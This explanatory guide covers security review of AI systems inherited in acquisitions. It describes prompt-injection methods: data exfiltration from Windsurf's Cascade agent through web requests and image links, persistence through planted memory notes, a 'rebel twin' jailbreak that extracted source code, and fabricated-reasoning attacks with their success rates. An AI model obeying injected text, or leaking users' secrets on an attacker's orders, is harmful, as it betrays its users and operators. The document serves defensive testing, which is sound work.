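# Red-teaming and prompt-injection testing of AI systems inherited in an acquisition

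## What does a buyer take over with an AI system, and how can it be attacked?

When one company buys another, it takes over the other's computer systems. Many of these now contain a language model, such as a chatbot on the help page or a program that looks up orders and issues refunds. An inherited system is an AI application, agent or model that the buyer acquires in this way. The buyer also acquires the system's flaws, and one way to find them is red-teaming, an authorised attack on a system to learn how it fails. Much of that work concerns prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user.

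By Bain & Company's count, nearly half of technology deals in 2025 had an AI component, up from one in four in 2024, according to its press release *Global M&A poised to sustain momentum in 2026 after great rebound* (2026). The release does not define "AI component", and the count may exclude companies that only run a support chatbot. Black Duck, a firm that audits acquisition targets, points out that chatbots have become standard features of business software. The share of technology deals in which the buyer takes over a language model is therefore probably higher than Bain's figure.

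The buyer and seller agree the terms of a deal at signing, but ownership passes at closing, often weeks or months later. Until then the seller still runs the AI systems, and the buyer may attack them only as far as the seller allows. The law firm Reed Smith advises buyers to negotiate a right to adversarial testing before closing, under rules that protect the seller's trade secrets. After closing, the buyer can authorise its own tests, although a supplier that hosts the model may have terms about attacks on its service.

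By then the people who could explain the system may have left. An engineer who added an odd line to the chatbot's instructions after an incident knows why it is there, but the buyer sees only the line. Documents often don't supply the missing explanation. Many of the start-ups that Black Duck evaluates have no AI policy, and where one exists it is often a paragraph in an employee handbook. Black Duck sells the reviews it recommends and gives no counts, so this is a practitioner's impression. The seller also had an interest in keeping the price high. Reed Smith notes that sellers know intimately how their AI behaves and where it fails, while buyers depend on the seller's contractual statements, their own inquiries and outside assessors. A demonstration on well-chosen questions can mislead a buyer without anyone lying. Sometimes the seller doesn't know how the system behaves either, since separate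 organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application on top, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, observes.

### The parts of a deployed system

A working chatbot or agent usually has most of the parts below, and they reach the buyer in different states.

| Part | What it does | What a new owner should know |
|---|---|---|
| Model, or a subscription to one | Produces the text | The buyer gets either a file of weights (the numbers that make up the model) or an account with a supplier, who may change or retire the model |
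| System prompt | Gives the model the operator's standing instructions | The text transfers, but the reasons behind it often don't |
| Retrieved documents | Supply facts from outside the model, such as help pages or contracts | Anyone who can edit a document can put words in front of the model |
| Memory | Keeps notes from one conversation to the next | Old notes remain after the sale, including any that an attacker planted |
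| Tools | Let the model read mail, query records or run code | Each tool adds to what a hijacked model could do |
| Access tokens | Let one application act in another without a password | A token can go on working under the new owner until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Logs | Record inputs, replies and tool calls | They may hold the only trace of earlier attacks, and private customer data too |
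| Supplier contracts | Set terms for the model, the hosting and the data | They may restrict testing, or require consent to a change of owner |

A language model that can call tools is an agent. An attacker who steals an AI system's access tokens can use them directly, without fooling the model. This happened in 2025 with tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot that the software company Salesloft had acquired.

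### One message on its way through

An acquired software firm might have a support agent that answers billing questions. A customer types that the March invoice looks wrong. Ordinary software, called the orchestration layer, assembles one long text: the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, any notes from memory, and the customer's message. The model reads this text and writes a request to look up the invoice. The orchestration layer, not the model, then takes the access token out of storage, fetches the record from the billing system and adds it to the end of the text. The model reads the whole text again and may write another request, such as one for the customer's earlier emails, which are added the same way. After a few rounds, the model writes an answer. The orchestration layer sends it to the customer, and a copy is kept in the log if logging is on.

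One of those emails may contain a sentence that an outsider wrote for the model to read. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) represents the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is everything from elsewhere, such as documents, tool results, web pages and memory. The model should follow s and u but should not act on instructions in d. An attacker places a text x inside one piece of d. The attack works if the model obeys x and its response goes against what the operator wanted in s or what the user wanted in u.

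That division exists in the notation, but the model itself gets a single stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), with markers that show where a user's turn or a tool's result begins. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. A database can separate the two. If a programmer uses a parameterised query, the database engine cannot run a customer's text as a command. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), from Schneier on Security, describes a similar separation in telephone networks. Control signals once shared a channel with voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch, until a new standard in the 1980s gave the signals their own channel.

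Developers train models to follow the markers, so how well the markers work has to be measured. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's reply and the model's private reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to identify a passage's marked role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the markers. The researchers next applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers and 83% with all markers removed. It scored 85% again when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text, so the wrong label made practically no difference.

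Attacks also succeed more often when the model is more confused about who is speaking. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. This is a correlation, and hard and easy targets might differ in other ways. Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment with an attack that slips fabricated reasoning into a user's message so that the model treats it as its own conclusions. When a second model rewrote the fabricated reasoning to keep the argument but remove its characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The experiment used OpenAI models released in 2025. Newer models may resist the attack better, but an inherited product may well still run on a model of that age.

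### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker hides it in content the system reads, such as an email or a web page. David C gives the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate can add hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, without needing access to the tool. NIST distinguishes the two types by who the attacker is. A direct attacker is the system's main user, while an indirect attacker is a third party who controls a resource the model will read, and the user is often the victim.

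Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built mock applications on GPT-4 with search, email, an address book and a memory. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding text in the code of a web page that the assistant read from the browser's sidebar. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but similar text worked when it came from a web page. In the mock email application, a poisoned message caused the model to read the address book and forward the message to other people, whose own assistants might then read it.

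The memory experiment by Greshake and colleagues is the most relevant to acquisitions. An injection caused the model to store part of the attack text in its notes. After a reset, the model behaved normally until a user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the injection took effect again. By the same mechanism, text that someone planted before closing could take effect under the new owner, though this is an inference because the researchers were not studying acquisitions. They also demonstrated attacks without reporting success rates, and some attacks were fragile. Injections aimed at the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

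The damage an injection can do depends on what the model can reach. David C, who doubts anyone will ever fully fix the flaw, advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. For a chatbot with no tools or private documents, the worst may be a wrong or embarrassing answer. The billing agent could send one customer's invoices to another customer or to a stranger.

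In August, OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, issued a new edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection again ranked first, although relatively few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as synonyms, which Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, has tried to correct. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, which distinguish the two by what they attack. Jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters inside the model, for instance to get instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection attacks an application, and is possible only if the application combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text.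 The action an injection requests can be harmless in itself. For example, a mail assistant should be able to forward an email, but not on a stranger's orders, and a filter for harmful content has nothing harmful to detect in the request.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in practice, since an attacker can inject a jailbreak, and NIST classifies both as attacks by prompting. A buyer should still distinguish them when reading a seller's documents. The company that trained the model may have tested it thoroughly for jailbreaks, but it could not have tested the seller's billing agent, with the seller's tools and tokens, for injection.

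### Four kinds of test and what each produces

An automated scan sends known attacks to the system and lists the ones that worked. It is cheap and repeatable, but it can miss weaknesses specific to the application. In a penetration test, people attack an agreed part of the system for an agreed time and report each finding with evidence and usually a suggested fix. Black Duck describes one such test in which the tester asked a chatbot to play a game where it imagined a rebel twin that ignored the rules. The tester compared what the twin would reveal with what the chatbot refused to reveal, and used the comparison to work out prompts that extracted source code and internal configuration details.

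A red-team exercise starts from something an attacker would want, such as the customer list, and lets the team choose how to get it. The team might combine a poisoned document with an access token that has too many permissions and a log that nobody reads. It then reports how far it got, and often whether anyone noticed. In an audit, which need not involve an attack, the auditor compares documents, settings and working practice with a standard or with the seller's own claims, and judges where they match. An audit can establish that a company has a rule about what data its chatbot may access, but the other three test whether the chatbot can be persuaded to break it.

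People in the field use these names loosely. Black Duck's audit team breaks into chatbots, and Damianakis and Psounis call their fully automatic attacker a red teamer. A buyer who receives a "red-team report" from the seller has to read it to learn which kind of work it describes.

Many such reports contain an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two shares can differ widely. If testers try each of 100 scenarios ten times and succeed exactly once in 40 of them, the rate is 4% by attempt and 40% by scenario. Damianakis and Psounis count by scenario and write ASR@k for the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds.

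The choice of k matters a great deal. Their tests used AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the agent. One fixed injection, tried once, succeeded in 10.4% of the scenarios. Their own attacker, which makes many attempts and revises its text after failures, succeeded in more than 70% with the same model and tasks. It was also given the user's request and the result of each attempt, information that an outside attacker would rarely have.

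## What has gone wrong with inherited systems, and how often?

*How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches* (Liang, Srinivas and Xue, 2025) followed 5,072 public firms in the United States from 2004 to 2021 and found that firms that made more acquisitions had more data breaches. The increase was larger when the buyer and the target were in different lines of business, and when the deal got more media coverage. However, firms also grow when they buy others, and larger firms offer attackers more to steal, so growth may explain part of the pattern.

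They also found that purchases of more vulnerable companies led to fewer breaches than purchases of less vulnerable ones, which is hard to explain. Perhaps buyers inspect a company more closely when they already suspect weak security, but that is only a guess.

*M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) estimates that the probability of a data breach at American hospitals was about 6% around a merger, compared with about 3% at hospitals whose own mergers were still at least two years away. Clement matched the dates of mergers from 2010 to 2022 with the breach reports that hospitals must file with the federal government, and looked at the year before and the year after each closing. The comparison group included only hospitals that later merged, because hospitals that never merge may differ from those that do.

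| Kind of breach | Comparison group | Merging hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach, both years | about 3% | about 6% |
| Hacking, both years | 0.52% | 2.6% |
| Hacking, year before closing | 0.14% | 1.41% |
| Hacking, year after closing | 0.38% | 1.19% |
| Misconduct by insiders, both years | 2.7% | about 30% higher, not statistically significant |

Most of the increase came from hacking, and it began before the deals closed. The two hospitals cannot have joined their computer systems by then, so Clement attributes the early rise to publicity, which gives hackers information about both parties. After closing, the more likely cause is the difficulty of connecting two incompatible systems. The increase was smaller in deals that involved a publicly traded hospital, which Clement attributes to better management of internal risks.

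The hacking figures are somewhat uncertain. A rate of 0.14% is about one in 700, so a few more or fewer incidents would change the tenfold ratio considerably. People preparing a merger may also discover and report old breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If the pattern holds in other industries, it is a problem for buyers because the risk rises before they control the systems.

TechRadar's *Ransomware hackers attack SMBs being acquired to try and gain access* summarises research by the security company ReliaQuest on Akira, a ransomware group. In every attack that ReliaQuest analysed between June and October 2025, Akira got in through equipment the victim had inherited by acquiring another company. This was usually an unpatched SonicWall appliance, which lets staff reach the office network from outside. The buyers did not know they owned these devices.

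ReliaQuest started from attacks and worked back to acquisitions, so its finding doesn't show how many acquisitions are followed by ransomware attacks. The attacks it examined may not be typical of Akira's attacks either. It is also unclear whether Akira chose companies because of a sale or attacked vulnerable devices, some of which happened to belong to acquired companies.

None of this research measured AI systems. Liang and colleagues' data end in 2021, Clement counted hospital breaches of every kind, and Akira got in through network equipment. The figures are a reason to review inherited computer systems in general, but they don't show whether a chatbot is more likely to fail after an acquisition than one that keeps the same owner. The evidence on AI systems consists of individual cases.

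### Drift: stolen tokens and no prompt injection

On 13 February 2024, Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, announced its purchase of the chatbot company Drift (Salesloft, 2024). Drift's customers could connect the chatbot to their other software, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection required an access token, and Drift kept the tokens in its account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

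From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). They queried records of customer accounts, users and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and then searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. They deleted the records of their export jobs, but the logs survived. On 9 August they also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

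Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Larsen and colleagues at Google warned that the problem extended beyond Salesforce and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the platform as compromised. Larsen told The Record (*Salesloft*) that Google knew of at least 700 victims. They included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

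The earliest known intrusion in the Salesloft case was into the buyer's systems, more than a year after Salesloft bought the Drift chatbot. The known facts therefore don't fit well with the idea that the purchase brought in a hidden flaw that later caused the breach. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack*, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They also explored both companies' systems before they reached Drift's cloud account. Salesloft said that a weakness in Drift was not the cause.

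The attackers didn't need prompt injection either, so the tokens would have been just as easy to steal if Salesloft had tested Drift for it and fixed every weakness.

SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) notes that nobody has publicly explained how the attackers entered the GitHub account or exactly how they obtained the tokens from AWS. Its partly speculative reconstruction is that they found AWS keys in the stored code. SpecterOps sells software for mapping attack routes, but its main observation doesn't depend on the missing details. Customers who connected Drift made the safety of their Salesforce data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud account, and most of them probably didn't realize it.

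It is also unclear from the public accounts whether Drift already stored its tokens this way when Salesloft bought it. If it did, Salesloft had about 18 months to change the arrangement; otherwise, the weakness arose under Salesloft's ownership. Either way, Salesloft should have examined the tokens early, whatever the state of the chatbot.

### Windsurf: unanswered reports during a sale

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent called Cascade. On 30 May 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red reported to the company that prompt injection could make Cascade leak a developer's secrets. Windsurf acknowledged the report a few days later but answered no further questions.

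Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other senior staff in July, and on 14 July Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it had signed an agreement to buy the rest of the business. The silence began about six weeks before that announcement, so the sale cannot fully explain it. The sale may have prolonged the silence, since people who knew about the reports could have been among those who left.

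Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* describes two ways an attacker can steal data. In both, the attacker hides instructions in a source-code file, and the attack starts when a developer asks Cascade to analyse that file.

- **Reading a web page.** Cascade has a tool that fetches web pages, and it could use the tool without asking the developer. Fetching a page means sending a request to the website, and the request can carry data. The hidden instructions made Cascade read a file of passwords and keys from the developer's project and include them in a request to the attacker's site.
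- **Displaying an image.** Cascade could show images from any website in its replies. To display one, the editor has to request it from the site that hosts it. An attacker could therefore make Cascade write an image address with the stolen data inside, and the editor would send the data when it tried to load the picture.

A second post, Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, reports that the agent, Cascade, could save notes for later conversations without the developer's approval, and that injected text could make it save the attacker's instructions. Combined with the image method, this let an attacker receive information from later conversations too. The image could be a single transparent pixel, so the developer would see nothing unusual.

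Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated similar persistence in a mock application two years earlier, but this time it worked in a commercial product during a sale. Any poisoned notes would have been in individual users' saved memories, where a new owner inspecting only the company's own servers might not find them.

Embrace The Red recommended that agents propose notes and let the user decide whether to keep them. Cognition's own agent, Devin, already used this safer design, but the product Cognition was buying did not.

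Embrace The Red published its findings about three months after the original report, leaving out the attack text because the flaws had not been fixed. Windsurf then replied that it would work on fixes but gave no date.

HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025) describes a similar leak that began with instructions hidden in a project's introductory file. The leak used a web request and an image link, and it worked even when the developer had switched off automatic execution. HiddenLayer reported it on 1 August, after Cognition had signed the acquisition agreement, and had received no answer by 18 September. When HiddenLayer published on 17 October, it listed version 1.12.12 and all older versions as vulnerable and recorded no fix.

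These were demonstrations by researchers, and neither source reports a victim. But prompt injection worked in a product that was being acquired, and outsiders had told the company about it before Cognition signed. A buyer that asked for all correspondence with security researchers could have learned of the May report without running any tests.

### Did Cursor fix its flaw before closing?

Cursor is another code editor with a built-in agent. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reported on 16 June that SpaceX had signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). The security company Mindgard had reported a flaw in Cursor the previous December, and it was still unfixed at signing. Cursor probably fixed it about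 two weeks before the purchase closed, though this has to be inferred from separate pieces of evidence.

The flaw was in how Cursor searched for Git, the program it uses to track changes to code, and had nothing to do with language models. On Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the project folder itself. If an attacker put a malicious program with the right name in that folder, Cursor ran it as soon as a developer opened the folder. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a harmless demonstration in which the planted program was a renamed copy of the Windows calculator. Cursor kept opening new calculator windows for as long as the project was open.

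Mindgard reported this flaw to Cursor's security address on 15 December 2025 and got no confirmation, so it posted on LinkedIn asking for a contact. Cursor's head of security then explained that an automated process had failed and invited Mindgard to report through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. HackerOne first closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it the same day after reproducing the flaw. HackerOne confirmed delivery to Cursor on 20 January 2026. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but got no substantive answer, and published the details on 14 July.

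Mindgard asks whether the SpaceX deal distracted Cursor but offers no evidence of a connection. It is possible, though most of the silence came before the signing in June.

Sources give conflicting accounts of the fix. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, wrote on 28 July that Cursor had patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard published. A customer on Cursor's forum, in the thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, cited press reports that dated the patch to 13 July. But after publishing, Mindgard maintained in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that nearly 200 releases had gone out without a fix.

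In an August 2026 update to *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor said that its editor no longer looks for Git in the open folder and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026), a log of software releases, shows the stable version moving from 3.13.10 to 3.13.21 on 27 July and from 3.13.25 to 3.14.7 on 31 July. Version 3.13.25 therefore reached ordinary users between those dates, at least two weeks before SpaceX became Cursor's owner.

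The earlier date may mean that an earlier version already contained the fix, or that Cursor changed the code on 13 July and released it later. Either way, SpaceX signed the deal while the flaw was unfixed and completed it after a fix was available, although customers who had not updated were still exposed.

The companies also disagreed about whether this was Cursor's problem. Cursor argued that customers choose which projects to open, and that its reward programme generally excludes reports that depend on a project already containing malicious material. It pointed to a setting called Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. It also admitted that it should have replied to Mindgard sooner. Mindgard countered that the setting was off by default and that restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. It also argued that developers open unfamiliar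 projects to inspect them and don't expect that to run anything.

Mindgard has the stronger argument. Developers of several other Git tools had already taken responsibility for fixing the same weakness, and Cursor eventually made the same kind of change. INCIBE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. A company may reasonably decline to pay a reward for a report, but that decision is a poor guide to how dangerous the flaw is. A buyer who asks only for a list of accepted vulnerabilities could miss a serious one that the seller has classified as out of scope.

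Poor communication also caused problems. The customer on Cursor's forum wrote that their security team had paused use of the product because there was no official statement to check. Cursor later confirmed in the same thread that it had changed the underlying behaviour, and promised to work on how it announces such fixes.

Researchers kept finding related problems around the time of closing. On 11 August, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) described another way for a project to run commands before the developer had agreed to trust it. Cursor had fixed that bug in three days and then closed the report as merely informative. In September, *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported eight flaws that let a project's Git settings run commands through seven coding agents. Four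 were still unpatched at publication, though not necessarily in Cursor. SpaceX had bought a product with a recurring kind of weakness, and checking that Cursor had fixed Mindgard's finding would not have uncovered the others.

### Two older cases: TIO Networks and Starwood

The AI cases are recent, and their legal consequences are mostly unsettled. Two older acquisitions, neither involving AI, have a longer record. The new owner found a breach within months of closing in one case and after two years in the other.

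PayPal completed its purchase of TIO Networks, a Canadian company that processed bill payments, in July 2017 for about $233 million. In November it suspended TIO's operations after discovering security vulnerabilities. On 1 December it announced that its investigation had found signs of unauthorised access to places where TIO stored personal information, and that the breach might affect about 1.6 million customers. PayPal had not yet connected TIO's systems to its own, and said its own customers' data remained secure.

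The review found the intrusion and allowed PayPal to shut the system down, but it came too late to affect the price. PayPal had owned the business for less than four months when it had to suspend the service. Shareholders sued, arguing that the November announcement had mentioned vulnerabilities but concealed an actual breach. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2019, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the following year. PayPal's main loss was therefore the business it had just bought, and it faced no penalty on the scale of those that followed the Starwood breach.

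Attackers entered the reservation system of the hotel group Starwood in July 2014. Marriott agreed to buy Starwood in November 2015 and closed the deal in September 2016, without knowing about the intrusion. It kept using Starwood's reservation system with the attackers still inside. In September 2018, two years after the deal closed, a monitoring tool flagged an unusual query to the guest database. Marriott investigated and announced the breach that November. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office later estimated that the breach affected about 339 million guest records worldwide.

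The British regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million in October 2020, down from the £99 million it had proposed the year before. In October 2024 Marriott agreed to pay $52 million to 49 American states and the District of Columbia. It also settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. That settlement required a comprehensive security programme and also covered later breaches at Marriott.

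The British decision is more informative for a buyer. The regulator fined Marriott for inadequate security from May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law, took effect. By then Marriott had owned Starwood for 20 months. The regulator accepted that a company may be unable to examine a competitor's systems in depth during a takeover, and it did not base the fine on Marriott's checks before the purchase. The faults it identified included poor monitoring of privileged accounts and of the databases holding guests' information, which Marriott could have corrected without knowing that an attacker was inside.

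## In what order should the review be done?

The steps of a security review need a fixed order because an early step can spoil a later one. A new owner that restarts a chatbot and cleans up its settings on the first day may erase the only trace of an earlier attack. If the owner connects the chatbot to its own network before testing, an intruder may gain access to both companies. The law also limits what the buyer can do before the deal closes.

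Little published guidance covers AI security testing in acquisitions, so this sequence combines general advice on merger security with what is known about the weaknesses of language-model applications.

### Before closing: records first

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) advises merging organisations to start by exchanging security test results and registers of past incidents, which it considers faster and more accurate guides than strategies, policies and risk assessments. For an AI system, the buyer should also ask for every report from outside researchers, including any that went unanswered, since Windsurf and Cursor both had serious reports open when their deals were signed.

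KPMG's *Mitigating cyber threats in TMT M&A* (2025) places questionnaires, interviews and document review in the 30 to 60 days before signing. KPMG, which sells these services, also recommends an early compromise assessment, a search for signs that an intruder is already inside. KPMG reasons that malware can lie dormant until the companies combine their systems, and then reach the larger company.

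The seller's answers need checking too. In *Cybersecurity in M&A transactions*, Steenkamp, Bruce and Horder suggest comparing a sample of the seller's claims with its support tickets, logs and change records. If the seller says that a person approves every refund its agent issues, the buyer can pick ten refunds and ask who approved them.

*Cyber Security in Corporate Finance* (2024), a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes two anonymous cases that show the value of checking early. In one, checks between signing and completion uncovered an undisclosed breach at a telecoms business, and the buyer withdrew. In the other, a buyer paid for a company's intellectual property and learned only afterwards that an intruder had been in the network for years and was selling that same property.

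However, sellers have good reasons to be cautious. A report of an unfixed flaw can show readers how to exploit it, and the deal may still collapse. As a compromise, an outside assessor can read the full reports and tell the buyer only how serious each flaw is and what it would cost to fix.

### Permission to test a live system

Attacking another company's chatbot without permission may be a crime, even for a buyer that has signed the purchase contract. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must act solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to improve security. A buyer that wants the results to bargain over the price may not qualify. The policy also covers only federal criminal charges, so the seller could still sue.

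Prosecutors may still charge someone who has permission to use one part of a computer but knowingly enters another, such as other users' email. That boundary is easy to cross with an agent, since a tester with an ordinary customer account might type one injection and receive another customer's invoice.

British law offers less protection. In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described a planned legal defence for researchers that would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming it was real. They would also need an accreditation that only about 300 people held. A prompt-injection test goes well beyond scanning, so a buyer would need written permission even if Parliament passed the plan unchanged.

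The seller can give permission only for what it controls. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud, may test their own infrastructure without prior approval, but only for listed services. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, adds that they may not test the AWS services themselves or any infrastructure outside their own account. Until the deal closes, the account belongs to the seller, so the buyer's testers have to work under the seller's authority. AWS's *Load and penetration testing* rules out customer penetration tests for Connect Customer, Amazon's contact-centre service. If the seller's AI support agent runs on it, the buyer may have to rely on AWS's own assurances or test the agent's other parts elsewhere.

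Microsoft has not required advance approval for tests on its Azure cloud since 2017, but customers and the testers they authorise must follow its rules, which also cover AI services. In its reward programme for AI flaws, Microsoft forbids researchers to access data that isn't wholly their own and tells them to stop if they come across customer data, which is a sensible rule for any early test. A model supplier may also prohibit attempts to defeat its safeguards. If it suspended the seller's account over an unannounced test, the live chatbot would stop working for customers too.

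The written permission should therefore be specific. Wiz's *What is Azure penetration testing?* recommends naming the cloud accounts in scope and stating whether the test includes shared services, connected services and production systems. For an agent, the permission should also list the tools testers may trigger and the phone number of someone who can stop the test.

### Reviewing without taking control

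In the United States, the parties to large deals must notify the government and wait before closing. A buyer that takes control of the business during this waiting period is "gun-jumping". In January 2025, the Department of Justice announced a $5.6 million settlement with three oil companies (*Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty*). After Verdun agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion, EP allegedly let Verdun and a sister company make everyday business decisions, including halting planned drilling. This was the second gun-jumping settlement in a few months, after one for $3.5 million (Gibson Dunn, 2025).

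Some of the alleged conduct could easily occur in a security review. Winston & Strawn's *FTC Imposes Record $5.6 Million Civil Penalty to Settle Gun Jumping Charges* (2025) lists the buyer's approval of ordinary spending and its "unfettered" access to competitively sensitive information. Mondaq's *FTC Secures Record Breaking Gun Jumping Fine* adds that Verdun's staff allegedly used confidential information from the deal's document store to set prices while the companies were still competitors.

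An AI system may contain that kind of information. The system prompt of a sales chatbot might state the largest discount it can offer, and its logs might show what each customer asked for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recommends outside consultants or a "clean team" for sensitive material. A clean team is a small group that excludes anyone who works on pricing or strategy, and a lawyer reviews its reports before other staff see them. If the buyer and seller compete, a clean team should handle the prompts and logs.

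The buyer can still set conditions. Steenkamp and colleagues, writing about Australian deals, suggest requiring the seller to patch critical flaws before completion and to get consent before making material changes to its security tools or suppliers. But Mondaq warns that under American law, approval rights can amount to control if they have no exception for ordinary business. A cross-border deal may have to satisfy both countries' laws. A sensible clause would let the seller repair its chatbot or replace a failing supplier without asking the buyer when the need is urgent.

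### The first days of ownership

After closing, the new owner should first copy the records, because almost everything it does next will change them. The copy should include conversation logs, tool calls, saved memory, retrieved documents, the system prompt and its earlier versions, and a list of access tokens showing when each was last active. Suppliers may hold other logs and delete them on a schedule, so the owner should ask them the same day to keep those logs.

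The next step is to freeze changes. Staff can make urgent repairs but should not add tools or rewrite prompts, or the testers won't know which version they are attacking. A supplier can still update the model during the freeze, so the owner should lock the model version where the supplier allows it.

The two companies' networks should stay separate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that if one inherited system is already compromised, it can be trivial for an attacker to move into newly connected systems. It also warns that thieves can hide their copying among a merger's large data transfers, which is a reason to postpone those transfers. PayPal had kept TIO's systems separate from its own when it found the breach at TIO.

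An access token can let an inherited agent read the buyer's mail over the internet even if the two companies' networks are separate. So nobody should connect the agent to the buyer's mail, files or customer records during the review.

Replacing credentials takes longer than changing a list of passwords. Mitigant's *Effective Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes the identities used by an agent on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. The agent, its document store and the small programs that carry out its actions can each have a separate role with its own permissions, and there are also short-term and long-term keys. If the team replaced only the key that a developer remembers, the others would still work.

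For each credential still in use, the owner creates a new one with only the permissions the application needs, switches the application to it, checks that the application works, and revokes the old one. Tokens that can open customer records or send messages should come first, as the Drift theft showed. Afterwards, someone should watch for attempts to use the revoked credentials, which may come from a forgotten program or an intruder.

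Some tokens give access to customers' systems, and those customers may have to authorise the connection again. Moving an agent can also remove protections that are outside it. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a second login check may depend on the old company's staff directory, and it recommends asking former support staff about such controls.

### Preserve the evidence or cut access first?

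Preventing more harm conflicts with learning what happened. Revoking tokens at once can warn an intruder, who may then delete traces or switch to another way in. Restarting a system clears its working memory. Early changes also make it harder to prove what state the system was in at closing, which matters if the buyer wants money back. KPMG advises comparing the target's actual risks with the seller's statements while the buyer can still recover part of the price (the clawback period).

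On the other hand, delay gives a thief more time. The attackers in the Drift case copied customer data for at least ten days. ICAEW's list of actions after an attack starts with isolating the affected system. Preserving evidence comes further down, and changing credentials later still. That order is reasonable for an infected computer, which can do little once it is off the network. It works less well for a stolen token, because the thief can use the token from anywhere, even after the chatbot is isolated.

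Forensic copies remove much of the conflict. The team copies the disks, logs, memory and settings, and computes a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would change if the copy did. It stores the copies in a separate account where nobody can edit them. It can then revoke the tokens and investigate the copies for as long as necessary. Testers can also rebuild the agent from a copy and attack it as it was at closing, even after others have repaired the live version.

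An ordinary disk copy misses working memory, and the owner cannot copy a model that a supplier hosts. Watching a live intruder might reveal accomplices or other stolen credentials, but it puts customers' data at risk, and few new owners know the inherited system well enough to limit that risk.

By default, the owner should copy first, with a deadline of hours, and then cut access even if the copy is incomplete. If there are signs of active theft, the owner should revoke the relevant tokens immediately and then copy what remains. Disabling an account is usually better than deleting it, because deletion may also remove its history.

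### Finding the systems nobody listed

The seller's list will probably be incomplete, as no single record shows every language model in use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the most neglected systems are often those that no inventory includes, and ICAEW warns about "shadow IT", systems that staff run without approval. Language models are particularly easy to add this way because an employee needs only a payment card and a few lines of code.

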